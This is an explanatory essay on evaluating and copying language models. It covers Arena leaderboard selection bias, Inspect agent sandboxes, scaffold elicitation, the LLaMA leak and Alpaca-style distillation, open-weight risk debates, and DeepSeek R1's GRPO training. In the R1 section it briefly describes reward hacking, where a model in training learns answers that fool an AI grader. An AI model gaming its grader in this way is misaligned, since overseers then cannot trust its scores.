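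The Open LLM Leaderboard started as an internal tool and became a way for people to discover new models, according to Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, by one of its early participants. Its popularity gave developers a reason to tune their models to it. Biderman and colleagues report that some developers fine-tuned their models to match the leaderboard's exact format, down to the separators used by a particular version of the harness. *Challenging Human-Level Models* (2024) reports that Hugging Face introduced harder tests in 2024, as the best models approached human performance on the old ones, and that some models rose or fell by as many as 59 places. Tuning need not explain all of this movement, since harder tests can also reveal real differences that easier ones hide.

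Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 and which later became LMArena and then Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers, so there is no answer key to memorise. The site converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that sports rankings also use. For models A and B with scores *R*_A and *R*_B, it estimates:

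P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the time. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with the same other models and the votes are a fair sample.

### The dispute over selective submission

Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the sample was not fair. They analysed two million votes and 243 models, and found that a few companies had tested many private variants and could publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. According to the paper's later conference abstract, the resulting model entered the public ranking in second place.

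Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the variants are equally good, because the highest scorer is probably also the luckiest. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, the company where several of them worked. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena's operators published a response saying that the margins of error overlapped, so the scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from this kind of chance variation. With margins of about 20 points either way, as in this experiment, a standard calculation suggests that the highest-scoring of ten identical copies would on average score about 17 points too high.

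The paper's simulated gains are less convincing. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in another they report about 50 points from testing twenty, although testing more variants should raise the best score. The operators objected that the simulation depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the variants differed. They estimated the actual advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expected it to shrink towards zero as new votes arrived.

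The two sides disagree about data partly because they define open models differently. The operators objected that the paper put open models' share of the votes at only 8.8%, when the site's own figure was 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open models (8.9%) separately from open-weight ones (29.7%), and together these make 38.6%, close to the operators' total. Developers of closed models still received most of the data, which includes prompts that are useful for training. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators noted that another language model judges ArenaHard, so the experiment does not measure how human voters would respond. Still, the model gained little on other tasks, which suggests that a developer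 can tune a model to this style of test without making it much better in general.

Cohere competes on the site and the operators were defending their own product, but the Llama 4 release offers evidence that doesn't depend on either side's statistics. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operators acknowledged that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to appeal to human voters, and said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the version available on Hugging Face. Until then, anyone using the ranking to compare open-weight and closed models saw a score for weights that differed from the ones people could download.

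The operators denied that their testing rules were secret, since they had published them in March 2024. They also defended private testing, saying it was good if it helped developers meet millions of people's preferences, The Decoder reported. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as updated in April 2026, still lets developers test several variants privately. If a developer releases one of them, the site marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The new votes should correct most of the selection bias. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. However, it still shares conversations from private tests with the developers, who can use them to improve their models.

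### Inspect and the testing of agents

Votes on which model people prefer are of little help to a government that wants to know whether a model can break into a computer network. To test that, an evaluator has to let the model act over many steps and then examine the result. In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, free software for building such tests. An agent test in Inspect has four main parts.

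The dataset is the list of tasks, each with its instructions and usually a target result. In a typical security exercise, the instructions might be to break into a practice server and find a secret phrase, which is the target. The solver is the procedure for attempting the task. For a quiz question it may be a single call to the model, but for the security exercise it is a scaffold that works in a loop. The model proposes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model proposes another, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit on time or text. The scorer marks the outcome by comparing the answer with the target, running a program to check the work or having another model grade it. The sandbox is an isolated environment, often a temporary virtual computer, where the model's commands run.

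A quiz needs only questions, a simple solver and a scorer, but an agent test also needs a sandbox for the model to act in. Without one, the model's commands would run on the evaluator's own machine, where they could delete files or attack real systems, and changes made in one attempt could help or hinder the next. Without a suitable scorer, the evaluator would have to read long records of commands to find out whether the model had succeeded. Keeping the parts separate also lets an evaluator change only the solver to measure how much a better scaffold adds. Developers later used similar packages to train models.

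By 2026, Inspect had users outside the British government. METR had moved its measurements of task length from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, and Epoch AI was running benchmarks on Inspect. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than a hundred ready-made tests, many from outside contributors.

### Why a score is a lower bound

A score is only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later find a better prompt, tool or scaffold. It is not even a lower bound if the model had memorised the answers or someone had selected a lucky result. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academics report model capabilities, argues that a claim about a model's abilities describes only a testing configuration if it omits how the tester elicited them. It cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail a task without tools or a scaffold but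 succeed with better elicitation.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to estimate the size of such gains. They compared them using a measure called the compute-equivalent gain:

Compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

*C* is the computing used to train a model, and *C*′ is the computing that developers would need to train a model that did equally well without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, had learned through fine-tuning to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had taken 20 times as much computing to train, so they put Toolformer's gain on those tests at more than 20. Their other estimates included:

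| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser (WebGPT) | More than 13 on question answering | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | More than 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Running a model as an agent that plans and retries (LATS) | More than 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
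| Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on mathematics | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | About 2.5% | Unchanged |

The last row is a form of distillation. Most of the improvements in the study cost less than 1% as much as the original training, so many more people could afford to improve a leading model than to train one. Davidson and colleagues cite roughly $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000.

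Davidson and colleagues took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Most of the gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps a model with arithmetic but not with unrelated tasks. Developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release, so the same techniques would probably add less today.

Newer scaffolds can still help. *AI4AI at Test-Time*, published in August 2026, tested scaffolds that AI models wrote for GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 3,900 questions about what people know and believe. The best scaffold improved the results by far more than chance could explain. Together, a set of the top scaffolds corrected 97% of the unaided model's errors, but an evaluator would need to know which scaffold to use for each question to achieve that score. The strongest scaffolds also exploited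 regularities in the tests, in some cases by turning the questions into logic that ordinary code could solve. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to these tests and bring little benefit elsewhere.

A model may also be unable to learn to work without its scaffold. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), researchers trained a student model to reproduce the combined behaviour of a scaffold and a model of the student's size. In the settings they tried, the student still performed worse than the scaffolded model after they changed the data, the format of the reasoning traces and the length of training. On one kind of arithmetic problem, however, a model trained to reason at greater length matched and eventually beat a scaffolded model that reasoned more briefly. These results suggest that testing a model on its own can miss abilities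 that a fairly simple program would bring out, and that distilling a scaffolded product into a single model will sometimes fail.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers apply protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability they consider dangerous. The developer of a closed model can repeat its tests as scaffolds improve, and can tighten access if the results are worrying. A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw them, so its buffer has to allow for whatever other people may add to the model in the years it remains in use.

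## 2023 to 2024: leaked weights, imitations of ChatGPT and the debate on marginal risk

### The LLaMA leak

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code but, as CyberScoop reported, gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The link led to a torrent, in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no single server to get shut down. Someone also asked Meta, on its code page, to add the torrent link.

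Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Stable Diffusion's weights had leaked the year before, but its developer, Stability AI, was a start-up and had intended to publish them anyway.

The leaked models could continue a text but had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation. They were still strong for their size, because Meta had trained fairly small models for a long time. A memo by a Google engineer, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, lists what programmers did with them next. By 12 March, one programmer had LLaMA running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card. On 18 March, another ran it at a usable speed on a MacBook by storing each weight in four bits instead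 of the usual sixteen, which shrinks the smallest model from about 14 gigabytes to about 3.5.

### Alpaca and other cheap imitations

Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily (*How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT*, 2023) that LLaMA's arrival started a race to train it to follow instructions. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), a team at Stanford, were the first to do so. On 13 March they announced *Alpaca*, a version of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that they had fine-tuned on the output of text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model.

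They began with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and answers. They showed some of these to OpenAI's model as examples and had it invent more instructions and answer them, until they had 52,000. This cost less than $500, or under a cent per example. Fine-tuning LLaMA on the results took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100. The total of under $600 excludes what Meta had already spent on LLaMA.

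Five of the students then compared answers from the two models without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With so few comparisons, the judges' true rate of preference for Alpaca could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 58%. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited and that Alpaca seemed to invent facts more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974.

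The team prohibited commercial use because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms against using its output to develop competing models, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. They put a demonstration online with a content filter but later took it down, citing hosting costs and the filter's inadequacies.

Other programmers soon made the process cheaper with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, and full fine-tuning adjusts every number. LoRA leaves a grid *W* unchanged and learns a correction, which it builds by multiplying two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*:

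*W*′ = *W* + *B* × *A*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If *B* has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and *A* has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer. The programmer Eric Wang used LoRA to repeat Alpaca's training within hours on one consumer graphics card. People could also share the small correction without sharing Meta's weights, and the Google engineer believed that Meta's licence therefore did not apply to it.

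Several more imitations appeared within weeks. The costs below are those in the Google memo and cover training only, except for Alpaca's.

| Model | Source of the imitation data | Cost | Early comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (Stanford) | 52,000 outputs of text-davinci-003 | Under $600 | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 |
| Vicuna (several universities) | About 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online | $300 | About 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with GPT-4 as the judge |
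| Koala (Berkeley) | Freely available data, including conversations with ChatGPT | $100 | Users preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time |

Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that ChatGPT's users had already published, so they did not need to query OpenAI's service. A company cannot prevent this kind of copying by checking its customers and limiting their queries.

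### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

These projects used a limited form of distillation. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had described a fuller form in which the student learns from all the probabilities the teacher calculates, including those of wrong answers. For example, an image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is far less likely to mistake one for a carrot. A student that learns both probabilities also learns something about how similar the three objects are.

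A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

*q*(*v* | *c*) = exp(*z*ᵥ / *T*) / Σ_w exp(*z*_w / *T*)

Here *q*(*v* | *c*) is the teacher's probability for token *v* after the text *c*, *z*ᵥ is that token's logit, and the sum in the denominator covers every token *w* in the vocabulary. *T* is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities, so the student pays more attention to the unlikely tokens. In this invented example, the text so far is "She poured herself a cup of", and the vocabulary has only three words:

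| Next word | Logit | Probability at *T* = 1 | Probability at *T* = 3 | What a text-only service shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 | 73.0% | 54.0% | "tea" |
| coffee | 4 | 26.8% | 38.7% | Nothing |
| gravel | −1 | 0.2% | 7.3% | Nothing |

Training reduces a quantity called the loss. When the student can see the teacher's probabilities, its loss on one answer is:

*L*_full(θ) = −Σₜ Σᵥ *q*(*v* | *c*ₜ) × log *p*(*v* | *c*ₜ)

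When it can see only the text that the teacher wrote, the loss is:

*L*_text(θ) = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *c*ₜ)

The student's parameters are θ, and *p* is the probability the student assigns. Position in the answer is *t*, the token at that position is *y*ₜ, and *c*ₜ is everything before it, including the prompt. In the first formula, the inner sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and both models use the same temperature. In the second, the temperature is 1. Training averages the loss over many prompts.

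The second formula is a special case of the first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a copier who sees only the word "tea" has to assign it a probability of 1 and every other word a probability of 0. Only one term of the inner sum then remains, which leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. The copier cannot calculate the first loss because the service does not reveal *q*. The copier could estimate *q* by asking the same question repeatedly, but in this example the word "gravel" would appear only about once in 550 attempts, and the copier would have to repeat the process at every position in every answer.

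Mukherjee, Mitra and colleagues (2023) noted in *Orca* that OpenAI's closed service provided the logits of the five most likely tokens at each position.

Hinton and colleagues showed how much the full probabilities can convey. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits using a larger network's probabilities, but removed every picture of a 3 from the small network's training data. The small network then answered "3" too rarely. After the researchers corrected that bias, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. Its only information about what a 3 looked like had come from the probability of "3" that the larger network assigned to pictures of other digits.

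Text alone can still be enough to make a good copy of a model. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a large translation model translate the sentences it was trained on, then trained a smaller model on those translations. On English to German, this worked better than training the smaller model to match the large model's probabilities word by word. Their best small model ran ten times as fast as the large one with little loss of quality. A company that hides its model's probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient, but does not prevent it.

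### "We have no moat"

The Google memo became public on 4 May 2023. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett's decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau and reported that he had circulated it inside Google in early April. Sernau argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat, Buffett's term for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors away. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion, and that their best models were already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT. He expected customers to refuse to pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

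Google and OpenAI kept their models closed partly to control how people used them. Sernau called this control "a fiction", since anyone with bad intentions could choose a free model instead. He recommended that Google publish the weights of some of its smaller models.

Patel and Ahmad, who published the memo, wrote that they and other researchers they had asked disagreed with it. Much of Sernau's case for equal quality depended on tests like those in the table above, in which a person or GPT-4 chose the better answer. Sernau himself called Vicuna's test suspect and put more weight on Koala's, which had used human judges.

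### The "False Promise" experiments

Later that month, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) reported experiments that undercut this evidence. The team of eight behind the paper included all seven of Koala's creators.

The researchers trained ChatGPT imitations from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. One data set, meant to copy ChatGPT in general, contained about 50,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a published collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. A second, much narrower set contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT had generated in the style of the Natural Questions test.

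About 70 paid crowd workers compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4 showed the same trends when it acted as judge. The benchmarks gave a very different result. The researchers used MMLU, the programming test HumanEval and Natural Questions. On all three, the models trained on general conversations did no better than the LLaMA or GPT-2 model they had started from, and some did worse. The scores on Natural Questions were:

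| Model | No imitation data | General conversations | Targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT (for comparison) | 31 | – | – |

With the targeted questions, the larger model closed nearly two-thirds of the gap to ChatGPT. Copying a specific ability was therefore feasible, but ordinary conversations covered too few facts for the models to learn much from them.

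The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the imitation trained on the most data and 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. GPT-4 judged 57% of LLaMA's answers to have an authoritative tone, compared with 98% of the imitation's. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that crowd workers without expert knowledge had mistaken confident, tidy answers for correct ones. The researchers also showed the workers no programming questions, because they did not expect them to judge code reliably. The human ratings therefore left out programming, one of the abilities on which the benchmarks showed no progress.

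Adding imitation data barely changed the human ratings, but starting from a larger model raised both the ratings and the benchmark scores. Gudibande and colleagues inferred that a model acquires most of its knowledge in its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge. They thought that people who wanted better open models should build better base models, and that companies with a large lead in base models did have a moat.

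OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to avoid toxic language, and the imitations inherited this welcome trait, becoming less toxic as they learned from more of its answers.

The researchers cautioned that ChatGPT might have seen some of the test questions in training, which would exaggerate its lead. They also noted that they had used simple methods to collect data and had only fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers, whereas a copier could have ChatGPT grade the student model's own attempts. Even so, the study is good evidence against Sernau's claim that small models had nearly caught up, though it is weaker evidence of what a determined copier could achieve with more data.

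### How later work qualified the result

Gudibande and colleagues had written that broadly matching ChatGPT would require enormous and far more diverse data sets. Within weeks, Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft set out to show that such data could be obtained. To train Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters, they collected 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. They varied the instructions so that the responses would often include step-by-step reasoning, allowing Orca to learn methods as well as answers.

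Mukherjee and colleagues confirmed that earlier imitations looked better than they were. Vicuna reached 92% of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 was the judge, but only 64% of ChatGPT's score on professional and academic exams and 48% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Orca more than doubled Vicuna's score on the reasoning tasks and matched ChatGPT, although it still scored below GPT-4. Its training prompts came from a large public collection of academic tasks, which resemble exam questions more than ShareGPT's conversations do. Some of Orca's improvement may therefore be the targeted kind that "False Promise" had already found to be achievable.

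*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a similar distinction in three families of models. A handful of examples was enough to teach a model the right style, but on mathematics and multi-step questions it kept improving as the researchers added more. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests more directly what the working adds, by fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, in several ways and testing it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model scored 0.76% before fine-tuning, 3.43% after training on questions with bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning traces from closed models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The traces helped much less on harder problems from a test called MATH, where the model scored 11.25% after training on bare answers and between 12% and 16% after training on traces. Open groups relied heavily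 on traces in 2025, when they began copying models that reason at length before answering.

Whether a student also gains knowledge depends on how it learns. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented "facts" in the form of random tables of digits, which a model could know only by memorising them. They gave some teachers extra facts and others a new skill, combining facts in branching calculations. In their main method, the student wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token. Students learned the skill well, scoring 79% on unfamiliar kinds of calculation, compared with under 1% for a control group. They correctly answered only 13% of questions about a single new fact, and under 1% of questions that required several new facts in a row.

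The students learned many more facts when Tang and Yang reversed the direction of the loss, so that it penalised a student for assigning a low probability where the teacher assigned a high one. The two losses in the formulas above work in this direction. Tang and Yang's main method also requires the teacher's probabilities, so the title of their paper does not describe what a copier can learn from text alone. A copier can still teach the student a fact by asking the teacher about it and training the student on the answer, as "False Promise" did with its targeted questions.

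These studies support a narrower conclusion than the "False Promise" title suggests. Imitation from a modest number of conversations copies mostly style. Training on millions of well-chosen prompts, along with the teacher model's reasoning steps, can also transfer reasoning skill, though the student model remains weak on knowledge that the prompts did not cover.

### AlphaFold 3, rebuilt from its description

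In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. The paper described the method at length, whereas people copying ChatGPT had no detailed account of how OpenAI had built it. But DeepMind withheld the code and the weights, and researchers could use the model only through a website that limited what they could submit.

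Many biologists objected because DeepMind had released the code of AlphaFold 2. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the new paper for *Nature*, told GEN that outsiders had used the earlier code to make predictions in bulk and develop methods for particular kinds of protein, neither of which DeepMind had offered directly. He called the restricted release "a big step backwards". Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source* that several groups were working on open versions by June.

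They succeeded within months. The Chinese company Baidu described its version, HelixFold3, at the end of August, and the American start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September. In their own comparisons, both developers reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins. By 11 November, when DeepMind released its code, several companies had tools based on the published design, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), a summary of *Nature*'s report. MIT researchers published another version, Boltz-1, later that month.

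These copies were still useful after DeepMind's release, which allowed only non-commercial use. Drug companies needed an alternative, and Boltz-1's licence allowed commercial use. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, noted that researchers also had to apply for DeepMind's weights and wait two or three days for approval. The timing of the release is not evidence that the copies forced DeepMind to act, because the company had promised in May to release the model to academics within six months.

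Withholding the code and weights thus gave DeepMind a lead of about four months over the first copies, compared with 23 months for GPT-3 by Cottier's count. The copiers were faster partly because they had the detailed paper to work from. They could also train on a public archive of measured protein structures, and they needed far less computing power than GPT-3 had required. They could check their results against laboratory measurements, so a copy could not be judged a success on style alone, as the ChatGPT imitations had been.

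### Restrict early, or measure the added risk

In July 2023, Meta deliberately published the weights of Llama 2, LLaMA's successor. By then, policy researchers were arguing about whether developers should keep publishing weights as models improved.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made the case for restraint that September in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. They accepted that open release had brought large benefits and that most models should remain open, but argued that some models would soon be capable enough to cause extreme harm, for example by helping people build biological weapons or attack computer networks. Anyone with the weights could remove the safeguards, and the developer could never recall the model. For such models, they wanted developers to assess the risks first and keep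 the weights private, at least initially. They thought developers could achieve many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving outside researchers and auditors special access.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this line of argument in February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They did not dispute that people could misuse open models. Their complaint was that studies of misuse often failed to ask what the same people could already do with a search engine, a closed model or older software. A model that gives correct instructions for something dangerous adds little risk if the same instructions are in a library. They proposed to judge releases by marginal risk, using a framework of six steps:

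1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

The framework does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues considered the added risk from open models low at the time for automated discovery of software flaws, partly because defenders could use the same models. They considered it substantial for fake sexual images of real people, because open image generators had made these much easier to produce and defences were weak. For most kinds of misuse, they found existing research too limited to measure marginal risk.

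The two groups thus disagreed mainly about what to do while evidence was missing. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of added harm before anyone restricted a release. Seger and colleagues were concerned about future models, for which evidence of harm might come too late.

The US government took a position between them. President Biden ordered a study of powerful models with widely available weights in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The report weighed both the marginal risks and the marginal benefits of open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators chosen in advance, and be ready to act if the risks grew.

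### When small increments add up

Critics of the marginal approach object that it can approve a long series of small steps that together create a large risk. Suppose that *R*₀ is the risk at the start and Δₖ the amount that release number *k* adds. After *n* releases, the risk is:

*R*ₙ = *R*₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ

Suppose also that a government allows any release that adds no more than 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack, and that this chance starts at 1%. Twenty releases that each add the full 0.2 points would raise it to 5%. The government would have approved every one, because it judges each release against the existing risk, which includes the risk added by earlier releases.

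The spring of 2023 provides a small example of this reasoning. The Alpaca team decided that the benefits of publishing their recipe outweighed the risks. They argued that once the recipe was public, also releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk" because the recipe was so simple. Sernau then cited the free models already in circulation as a reason that Google's control over its own models achieved little. Each argument was reasonable given what had come before. But within about three weeks of LLaMA's announcement, people had gone from asking Meta for permission to use the model to training it cheaply to follow instructions and running it on a laptop, and nobody had decided whether the whole change was acceptable.

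The objection that small increases in risk accumulate is weaker when releases duplicate one another. If ten public models are equally capable, the last nine may add almost no risk, since an attacker needs only one. Defences can also improve between releases. The increases accumulate mainly when each model is more capable than the last, or makes a given ability cheaper or easier to use.

The "False Promise" results show that the imitations of 2023 gained fluent, confident prose, which is most of what a spammer or fraudster needs. They gained very little factual or technical knowledge, so they would have given much less help to someone trying to make a weapon. A single overall estimate of marginal risk would hide this difference, which is a good reason to follow the first step of Kapoor and colleagues' framework and examine each threat separately.

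A developer deciding whether to release a model can reasonably ask what that model would add to the existing risk, because withholding it will not remove the models already available. A government sets rules for all of these models, so it also needs to compare the current risk with a fixed starting point, such as what an attacker could do in 2022, and decide how large a total increase it will accept. The NTIA's plan to monitor the risk over time allows for this. However, if monitoring shows that the total has become too high, the government can restrict the next release but cannot recall the models that raised it, a weakness that Seger and colleagues had already identified.

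## 2025: open groups reproduce reasoning models and research agents

### What OpenAI revealed about o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. On the 2024 AIME, an exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model.

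Replicators learned from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the company had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning, and that the model's accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning on each problem. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the model's size, and it hid the reasoning traces, showing users a model-written summary instead. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) notes that outsiders could see how many tokens a trace contained but could not read it.

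OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's reasoning traces, including user experience, its wish to monitor unaltered reasoning, and "competitive advantage". Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, interpreted the last as meaning that OpenAI did not want others to train models on them. The concern was reasonable, since Microsoft's Orca had already shown how much a student model could gain from a teacher model's reasoning. But hiding the traces could not stop another developer from finding a similar training method independently.

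### DeepSeek matches o1's scores

Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the open-weight model R1 under the permissive MIT licence. It described its method in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) but did not release the training data or code.

| Test | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.3% | 96.4% |
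| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.9% | 63.4% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China, so the two models were not tested under identical conditions. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so R1's 0.6-point lead amounts to about a fifth of one problem. R1 had clearly caught up with o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, but it answered far fewer factual questions correctly.

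DeepSeek removed training text that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question, but acknowledged that this filter could have missed paraphrased questions. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it was written after DeepSeek collected the data for R1's base model. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 solved 80%.

### How the training works

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program marks each attempt, so nobody has to write out worked solutions. It collected about 26,000 mathematics problems, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the model's final answer with the correct one and awards 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek did not use another AI model to grade this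 work, because a model in training tends to find answers that fool such a grader, a problem known as reward hacking.

The algorithm that turns these rewards into changes in the weights is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. DeepSeek's researchers had introduced it in 2024. Each round has five steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used groups of 16.
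2. A program gives each answer a reward, *r*ᵢ.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they vary. This gives the answer's advantage, *A*ᵢ.
5. It adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

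Steps 3 and 4 amount to:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4), or about 0.433.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Second | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Fourth | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

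Some programs divide by three instead of four when calculating the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5, but the one success still has three times as much influence as each failure. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question. GRPO therefore needs a base model that already solves some of the problems some of the time. DeepSeek first tried it on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME.

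The last step has a limit, so that one lucky group cannot change the model too much. For each answer, the algorithm tries to increase:

min(*ρ*ᵢ × *A*ᵢ, clip(*ρ*ᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × *A*ᵢ)

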